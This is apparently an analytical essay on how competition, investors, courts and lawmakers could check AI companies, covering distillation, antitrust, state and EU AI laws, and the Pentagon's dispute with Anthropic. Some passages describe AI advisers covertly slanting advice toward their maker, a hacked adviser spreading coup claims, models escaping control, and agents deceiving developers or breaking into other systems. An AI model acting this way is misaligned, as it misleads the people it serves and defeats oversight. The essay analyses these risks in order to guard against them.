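Companies can gain influence without donating money when people move between them and the government that oversees them. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at President Biden's National Security Council, went on to lead national security policy at Anthropic. David Sacks, a technology investor, became the White House's "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. A regulator who hopes for a job at an AI company may hesitate to offend it. But an agency that refused to hire anyone from the industry would struggle to understand what it was regulating.

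Government contracts create a milder version of the dependence that Cotra describes. If a tax office spends three years building its systems around one company's model, the company can then raise its price or oppose a new law, knowing that the office would need years to switch. Buying from two suppliers costs more at first, but it lets the office credibly threaten to leave either one.

A contract can also let a company restrict what a government does. Forethought wants developers to write terms of service that forbid officials from using AI in a coup, partly because a head of state could not change such terms alone. These terms would also give a private company a veto over an elected government. Most people would welcome the veto if it stopped an illegal order to the army, but object if it stopped a lawful policy that the company disliked.

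AI advisers could give their maker influence that nobody notices. A legislator's aide might ask a chatbot to summarise a bill that would regulate the company behind it. The chatbot could describe the facts correctly but give more space to the bill's drawbacks than to its benefits. If 52 of 100 senators would otherwise vote for the bill, persuading three of them to vote against it would defeat it. Human lobbyists also try to change votes, but legislators know whom those lobbyists work for.

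Such a bias could be deliberate, like the secret loyalty in the Apex scenario, or arise by accident if a company trained its model to protect the company's reputation. Forethought treats misleading AI advice as a future danger. In its most extreme example, plotters hack an AI adviser that all the officers rely on and have it tell everyone at once that a coup already has the army's support.

Auditors looking for bias towards a model's maker would at least know which company it might favor, and knowing this helped in Lamerton and Roger's tests. They could ask the model for advice on two bills that are identical except that one targets the maker and the other a competitor, then compare the answers. Legislators could run a similar check by asking several companies' models about the same bill, though this would protect them less if every AI company opposed it.

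### Regulatory capture and Amodei's plan

An industry can capture regulation by weakening the rules, or a large company can do so by supporting strict rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Critics accuse AI companies of both. Weak rules expose the public to the companies' mistakes, while expensive rules may protect the public but leave fewer companies in the market.

Leading the Future's proposal to override state laws could weaken AI regulation. A single set of national rules would help startups by sparing them from following 50 different sets. But a company could then escape stricter state laws by persuading just the federal government to adopt lax rules.

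Sacks argued that the law Amodei proposed on 30 November would disadvantage smaller rivals. He called it regulatory capture and said the required assessments and tests "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", as VandeHei and Allen report. He added that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly predicts that more regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

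The economic reasoning is sound. Suppose complying costs every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue, while a startup with $5 million in annual sales would have to spend ten times its revenue. Investors would stop funding such startups, and Anthropic would face fewer competitors.

Amodei had answered this kind of criticism earlier in the year, before he published the plan, in a post on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's AI safety law, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic has also argued for testing frontier models more strictly than weaker ones. With exemptions like these, the startup in the example would pay nothing. Amodei also argued that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because the companies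 with the most chips have the advantage.

Sacks's objection is therefore strongest against a law with no exemptions, or with thresholds so low that ordinary businesses have to comply. It is weak against a rule that slows companies down, such as the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's plan, because the wait would hold back the leaders most and give followers time to catch up.

Anthropic could still gain from the law, but at the expense of its largest rivals rather than startups. It already slows itself down voluntarily, and the law would place similar burdens on OpenAI and Google.

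Exempting small developers makes a law fairer to newcomers but leaves more models unchecked. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Legislators could reduce this problem by basing the rules on what a model can do instead of on its maker's revenue, as long as someone pays for the capability tests.

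Amodei's plan would mostly strengthen the rules rather than weaken them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also writes that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would be unlikely to ask for these terms. However, Congress might keep the parts of the plan that help large companies and drop the rest, and Anthropic would then have to decide whether to oppose a law it had asked for.

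*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval. Liability is harder for a company to capture, because judges and juries decide each case and no single agency has to approve new models. But it gives a firm too little reason to prevent a harm larger than the firm is worth. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is not enough on its own.

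Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and fears that the state will leave the decisions to people like Amodei. Critics such as Sacks have the opposite concern, that Anthropic will use the state against its competitors. A legislature with its own technical experts could address both concerns, since it would not have to rely on companies to tell it which rules are necessary or what they would cost.

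## Whether markets would keep AI companies in check

A company with influence over legislators can still lose its customers. A bank that dislikes Anthropic's prices can buy from OpenAI or Google, or download a free model and run it on rented chips. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's essay proposing limits on superintelligence, Altman and Brockman write that competition "gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power".

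### How a close substitute limits a company

A rival's product limits what a company can charge. Suppose one company's AI model saves an insurer $1 million a year, while a competitor's model saves it $900,000 and costs $100,000. The insurer would gain $800,000 a year from the competitor's model after paying for it, so the first company can charge at most $200,000, whereas a monopolist could charge almost the full million.

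The same reasoning applies when a company demands something other than money. If a company threatened to cut off a ministry's AI unless the minister dropped a bill, the ministry would switch to another supplier if doing so were less of a burden than losing the bill.

In late 2026, the leading models are close enough for competition to keep AI companies in check. Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for about two years. In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second; the two had come out about a week apart.

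Ideas also move between companies through gossip, job changes and published clues. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But large companies also copy small ones, and they pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

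### Whether customers leave

Many customers have tried cheaper models, and most office work does not need the smartest one. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, because most Claude users get it elsewhere, as Epoch AI points out.

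Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in the same quarter, so cheap competition did not drive customers away from expensive models in large numbers. But it may explain some of Anthropic's price cuts.

Open-weight models can cost far less to use than closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared costs on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The gap was smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, at $6.12. But the investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2.

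A cheap model can also be expensive to use if it makes more mistakes. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If an attempt with Opus costs $1 and each failure costs *f* dollars to fix, the average cost per task is 1 + 0.15*f* with Opus and 0.10 + 0.35*f* with Ergo. Ergo is cheaper only if a failure costs less than $4.50. A failure on a hobbyist's website might cost less than that, but a bank's engineer could easily spend an hour finding one mistake, which would cost more.

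Switching to another company's model can take a lot of work. A programmer who uses a model to summarise documents may need to change only a line of code, but a company with 300 agents working in its accounts would have to test each of them again, because a new model will fail in different places.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models protect customers for longer than a second supplier does. Once a hospital has its own copy of a model, the developer cannot withdraw it, raise its price or quietly change how it behaves.

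Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, is the strongest evidence that such models can keep up. It finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a ranking by the evaluator Arena and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that K3 was much worse at cyberattacks than the newest frontier models.

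Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is 8 points, or about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, and Epoch AI's cyber index gave six to seven months in October. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April and judged it about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

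*How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on questions that resemble a public test, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the lag a customer with unusual work would experience.

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, which limits their value to an American government department seeking an alternative to an American company. Ergo and Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that the French company Mistral published in October, are therefore useful alternatives even if they are not the best open-weight models.

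Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than any single chip holds. Many users will rent the hardware from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which also hold stakes in the companies that make the closed models.

### How distillation narrows the gap

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to reproduce them. The second model learns from worked solutions and does not have to discover everything by trial and error. In early 2025 DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model and several smaller open-weight ones. The results, which Epoch AI reproduces, show how much ability survives:

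| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score in mathematics but less than half of R1's score in science. Distillation can therefore make a small model look more capable on a few tests than it is in general.

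Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a developer's computing several times as productive across a broad range of abilities. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation made their computing three times as productive, they would still be behind by a factor of more than three. A distilled model also tends to remain less capable than the model it was distilled from, although a developer that catches up cheaply has more money left for its own ideas.

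The American government treats large-scale distillation as theft. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi-K2 and Kimi K3, and that the companies had avoided detection by spreading their requests over many accounts and intermediaries.

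The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese companies, as MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports.

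Both governments have a point. The American agencies acknowledged that distillation is common in ordinary research, and American AI companies face lawsuits for training on other people's work. But opening false accounts to get around a supplier's terms is harder to defend as normal business. How much the Chinese companies gained is uncertain. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason they had caught up, while two people familiar with the companies called it one factor among several.

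It will be difficult to stop developers from training their models on a rival model's answers. In February Anthropic said that Chinese developers had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might also have. The surest defence is to stop selling the best model, but honest customers would then lose it too.

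### The case for a research commons

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects that a few private companies now decide who may work on frontier AI. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company's deeper mistake was to assume that the decision belonged to it.

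He proposes a research commons where scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing, strong models and a technical staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Researchers could then study dangerous systems without joining the companies that build them, and publish the mistakes they found.

Konwinski compares this to the early internet, where open protocols let anyone build a website without a telephone company's permission. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because copying a protocol costs almost nothing, while a frontier model costs billions to train and needs chips every time someone uses it. The open internet also did not stay competitive at every level. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, blame a lack of regulation for concentration in the cloud computing, search and mobile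 app markets on which AI now depends.

Konwinski concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would lead to inventions those companies had overlooked. Epoch AI is more sceptical that less money leads to better ideas, since Google and OpenAI developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models with plenty of computing power. A commons would probably do more good as an independent source of safety research than as a competitor, because it could find a flaw in a company's model with a small fraction of the chips needed to train such a model.

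### What investors, lenders and insurers can see

AI companies also have to please the people who finance them. If a company's agents delete a large customer's records, the company may lose sales, its shares may fall and its next round of funding may cost more.

Lenders have reason to be more cautious than shareholders because they never receive more than they are owed. Say a company owes $60 billion and will be worth $100 billion if it tests its next model properly. If it releases the model early, it has an even chance of being worth $180 billion or $10 billion. The gamble lowers the company's expected value to $95 billion but raises the shareholders' expected stake from $40 billion to $60 billion, because the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. The lenders can expect to recover only $35 billion instead of $60 billion, so they would want the loan contract to forbid an early release.

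A small risk of catastrophe hardly changes the terms of a loan. If a lender sees a 0.5% chance each year that a disaster will wipe out the borrower, it can charge about half a percentage point more in interest. On a $50 billion loan, this costs the company $250 million a year. If the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm to society is $50 billion a year, 200 times as much. The extra interest would also be worthless to the lender if the same disaster ruined it.

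Insurers can push companies to prevent common accidents. Thousands of firms have leaked data, so an insurer can estimate the cost of a leak and require backups or access controls before it sells a policy. But insurers have no claims history for a model escaping its developer's control. And if a company uses a model only internally, there are no customer complaints to alert insurers or investors to a problem.

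As a partial solution, the American nuclear industry pools liability for accidents. Each operator must buy private insurance, and after a serious accident at any plant, every operator can owe more than $150 million for each of its reactors. Operators therefore have a financial interest in each other's safety. A similar fund could give AI companies a reason to report a careless rival. But the law caps the nuclear industry's total liability at roughly $16 billion, and a fund of that size would cover very little of a $10 trillion disaster.

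### When competition stops working

Customers can switch only between models that companies sell. If the leading company keeps its best model for its own research, outsiders cannot compare it with rival models or distil it (train their own models on its outputs). The market for the company's older products might look perfectly competitive while the company pulls ahead in private.

Competition also weakens if progress outruns imitation. Consider a follower that is always four months behind and whose model is worth $1 million a year to a customer. If a model's value rises in line with its capability, the leader's advantage depends on how fast capability doubles:

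| Capability doubles every | Value of the leader's model | Most the leader can charge above the follower's price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $1.26 million | $0.26 million |
| 3 months | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Month | $16 million | $15 million |

The lag is the same in every row, but in the last one the follower's model is hardly a substitute for the leader's. Followers can shorten the lag only so far. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it. The table probably exaggerates the leader's power over ordinary customers, since an insurer, for example, may not need a model 16 times as capable. But an army would find such a model very useful if its opponent had one.

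Chip suppliers with stakes in several AI companies may have little interest in fierce competition between them. Amazon was due to hold 14.7% of Anthropic after Anthropic's listing and has about 5% of OpenAI. If OpenAI won business worth $1 billion in profit from Anthropic, Amazon would gain about $50 million on its OpenAI stake and lose $147 million on its Anthropic stake. Even without voting shares, Amazon could give scarce chips first to the company in which it had more at stake. Since a few suppliers control most of the computing power, a developer they turned away would have few alternatives.

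Even healthy competition mainly protects customers. It can prevent one AI company from dominating the others, but it can also speed up people's gradual disempowerment by making automation cheaper.

### Antitrust action against a dominant company

Governments can try to restore competition by suing a dominant company. But American law allows a company to become a monopoly by making a better product, so a plaintiff has to show that the company gained or kept its position by unfairly excluding rivals. A developer that pulled far ahead because its AI was better at research might not have broken any antitrust law.

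Lawsuits are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the case began. If AI capability doubled every year, it would grow about 30-fold in that time. In *Too little, too late*, Bill Baer, a former head of the department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, a former telecommunications regulator, argue that enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets.

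The Google case did have some effect on AI, because the judge barred exclusive deals for distributing the Gemini app. Google therefore cannot keep other chatbots off phones with the kind of deals it used to protect its search engine. Antitrust law works better against conduct like this, which is documented in contracts, than against a secret lead in research. The authorities can also challenge a merger or a large shareholding before it does harm, so Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are a more practical target than Anthropic's technical lead.

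*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A broad exemption could weaken antitrust authorities just as a company was becoming dominant, but one limited to safety talks would still let them bring cases over exclusive deals and mergers.

Breaking up an AI company would be easier in one respect than breaking up a railway, because a court could give each successor a complete copy of the AI model and divide the data centres between them. But both copies would have the same hidden flaws, and thieves would have two places from which to steal the model. The breakup would also create two evenly matched rivals, the situation in which the race model predicts the least caution.

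### Selling every model that a company uses

Cotra addresses secret leads more directly by proposing that companies sell every model they use internally. Competitors could then use the leading company's best model in their own research.

The rule would immediately force Anthropic, which has currently paused general releases, to either stop using a new model internally or sell it with weak filters. Stopping internal use would slow the company's research and make it test models before using them internally, before a flaw could do much damage to later models. Selling the model with weak filters would give criminals a better weapon.

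A company might technically comply with the rule and still keep its advantage. It could charge $1 billion for access, or provide so few chips that customers had to wait for weeks. Congress would therefore also have to regulate the price and the amount of computing offered. It would have to define what counts as a model in use, too, since developers train many experimental versions that nobody would want to buy. Congress could exempt a model until it had done research for a certain number of days.

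Even with equal access to a model, a competitor with 10,000 chips could run only a hundredth as many copies as a developer with a million. Cotra's rule would do more for a government, which could afford enough copies to inspect its own systems, than for a startup trying to catch up. The developer could also cut off a buyer, unless the law forbade it or made the developer hand over the model's parameters.

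American courts generally do not make companies share their products with rivals, so Cotra's rule would need new legislation.

### The conflict between spreading power and being careful

Competition spreads power among AI companies, but it also makes them less cautious. Karpf calls an unregulated race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

OpenAI has warned about both competition and concentrated power. In its 2018 Charter, it worried that competition would leave too little time for safety, and promised to stop competing with any careful project that was close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI said this would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Anthropic now leads and describes itself as such a project, but OpenAI is still competing with it. Merging their efforts would end a dangerous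 race between the two, but would create the kind of concentrated power that OpenAI warned against in November.

Open-weight models protect customers from a dominant supplier, but their developers cannot monitor or recall them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders a few months to prepare. If open-weight models caught up, customers would have an equally capable alternative to the large companies' models, but criminals would also have the newest tools on the day they came out.

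Power can be spread without adding another company to the race. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that Altman wants to distribute power by giving everyone access to AI, and that he does not mention a variety of competing providers. Wider access to one developer's model creates less pressure to compromise on safety than a new rival would. But a billion users who depend on the same company have little bargaining power if it changes the terms.

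## Whether governments would keep AI companies in check

Customers can leave an AI company and rivals can undercut it, but only a government can order it to stop. Such an order can also cover a model that the company never sells, which market pressure cannot affect. But officials have to learn that the model exists, decide that it is dangerous, and act while an order can still make a difference.

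### What a state can do to an AI company

Governments have leverage over AI companies because they issue permits for data centres and can restrict chip sales. A large data centre can draw a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as 800,000 American homes use, and its owner needs permits for the land, the power lines and often the cooling water. The owner cannot hide the building or move it abroad. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Netherlands restricts sales of ASML's chipmaking machines. If the US government applied similar controls at home, a company that defied it could not easily replace its chips or buy more, though the ones it already owned would keep working.

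The companies also rely on courts. Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments are contracts that courts enforce, and trade-secret law stops departing employees from taking the company's models to a rival. A company that openly defied the state would put these protections at risk. The state could also tax the company's profits, freeze its bank accounts and arrest its executives.

Governments' power over companies, including their police and soldiers, is a strong argument against the likelihood of an open corporate coup with anything like today's AI. The argument is weaker for a company that breaks no law, because officials need legal grounds to use most of their powers. They may also not want to use them if the army relies on the company's software or if they fear falling behind China. Police and soldiers are of little use against gradual disempowerment, in which nobody disobeys an order.

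### How long it took to control powerful companies

Governments have brought very powerful companies under control before, but usually slowly.

| Company | Early attempt at control | Decisive action | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Parliament's Regulating Act, 1773 | Britain takes over its territories, 1858 | 85 years |
| Standard Oil | Ohio sues, 1890 | Supreme Court orders a breakup, 1911 | 21 years |
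| AT&T | Justice Department sues, 1949 | Breakup takes effect, 1984 | 35 years |
| Ant Group | Regulators halt its share sale, 2020 | Founder gives up control, 2023 | 2 years |

The British Parliament first gained real control over the East India Company when the company was close to bankruptcy and needed a loan. Some members of Parliament owned shares in the company, and the government took full control only after the rebellion of 1857. If an AI company ran out of money before its data centres paid off, a government might have a similar chance to gain control over it.

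In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the state's Standard Oil company to leave the trust that ran the whole group. The owners eventually reorganised under New Jersey law and carried on. The federal government sued in 1906 and won in 1911. By then, new competitors had cut Standard Oil's share of American refining from about 90% to less than two thirds.

The AT&T case most closely matches the fear that a state might come to depend on one AI company. The Justice Department wanted to separate the telephone monopoly from its manufacturing arm, but the Defense Department relied on that arm for military work and opposed the split. A 1956 settlement kept AT&T whole but required it to license its patents. A second lawsuit, filed in 1974, led to the company's breakup.

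China moved much faster against Ant Group, a payments and lending company. Its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech on 24 October 2020. Ten days later, regulators stopped the company's $34 billion share sale, two days before trading was due to start. Ant had no independent court to turn to, and neither would a Chinese AI developer. Citizens also have a harder time restraining a government that can stop a company this quickly without justifying itself to a judge.

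Four famous cases cannot show how often governments succeed, but they do suggest that democracies eventually restrain a company if it doesn't change too much in the meantime. Even the federal case against Standard Oil took four and a half years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. Oil refining did not become many times more powerful during that case, as AI might during a similar one.

### What the AI laws now require

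California and New York have passed safety laws for the largest AI developers, and the European Union has rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
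| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million every eight minutes. The European maximum is larger, but it is based on the previous year's sales. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, so it could owe at most about $390 million for a violation this year, which is less than four days' revenue at its latest rate. The European Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, which would cost a company far more.

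California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Few other laws cover such models. The EU's rules apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market, so they may not cover a model used only for its developer's own research.

The California law still does not clearly cover events like those of 2026. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside tests meant to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore argue that it did not have to report an agent that broke into another firm's computers but hurt nobody.

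These laws don't let either state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but dropped it in a deal with the governor. The final law mostly requires companies to write a safety policy, follow it and tell the truth about it. This makes it easier to prove that a company broke its promises, but that only helps if the promises were worthwhile.

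### The White House accord and the bill that failed the same day

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

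The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

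This is a sensible design, and banks use something like it. But banks also have regulators who can read the reports and punish a bank that ignores them. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the AI companies' reports. The accord also contains no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke it but did not specify them.

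*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, the president's adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The promise might be partly enforceable through other laws. For example, shareholders could sue Anthropic if it falsely told them that an outside auditor had approved its controls. But a company that quietly hired a lenient auditor would be safe from such a suit.

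Earlier that day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made some of these controls compulsory. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

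Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting to Warner's request for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The outcome therefore does not show that most senators opposed the bill. Cruz thought it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, wanted a role for independent judges, and said that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He said he was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with senators from both parties.

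Two weeks earlier, Senate negotiators had been considering a stronger draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, those talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Congress had still passed no new AI safety law by early December, VandeHei and Allen note.

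The public would probably be safer if Congress replaced the state AI laws with a real federal power to block models. But if it replaced them with only a voluntary standard, the United States would have less regulation than it does now.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Without waiting for Congress, California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The legal advocacy organisation that sued earlier relied on the state's anti-hacking law, according to Görgen.

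A state can get information through a lawsuit that the new AI laws do not give it. California can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and its managers to testify under oath, including about employees' reported warnings that the company was not monitoring models properly. If the state wins, other developers will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen their agents escaping. A judge might also order changes to OpenAI's safeguards, which would probably affect the company's behaviour more than a fine would.

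But California filed the suit four months after the attack, and a contested case could take years. OpenAI has released new models in the meantime. Hugging Face could also recover from this break-in, and courts are much better at making a company learn from that kind of accident than at preventing one that kills everyone.

### Whether the Pentagon could compel Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest recent test of the US government's power over an AI company. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction on how the military could use Claude. The company dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These facts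 come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Alternatively, he might force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The two threats implied conflicting views of Anthropic, as a danger to the country and as indispensable to it.

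Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside their military work. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Two sets of court cases followed because the Pentagon had used two statutes. Anthropic sued in California on 9 March, and the judge suspended the main measures on 26 March, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. It weighed the government's needs during a military conflict against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a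 single private company", MeriTalk reported.

On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on almost everything, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The day after the Pentagon completed the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic to say they were "very close" to a deal. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

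On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that officials could not be sure it would work as needed in an operation. Lin had read similar evidence differently. In an incident that the government cited repeatedly, the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had promptly worked with the agency on a solution. The limits on the Pentagon's own version were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

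Together, the rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' military work, but do not let it punish those contractors for using Claude elsewhere. Both courts accept that the military can choose its suppliers.

So far, neither side has been able to compel the other. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the Pentagon went without Claude. The lost agreement cost Anthropic little, since $200 million is about 26 hours of its current revenue. The threat to its business with other customers was far more serious. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not dispute this. Without Lin's ruling, the company might have had to choose between its restrictions and a large part of its business.

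The Pentagon could do without Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that it had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Yet while the government argued in court that it could not trust Anthropic, it was discussing work with the company on the Mythos model in several sensitive areas. If Anthropic's models had been far ahead of everyone else's, Hegseth would have had a stronger motive to use the Defense Production Act, and a court would have had to decide whether the act covers a demand like this one.

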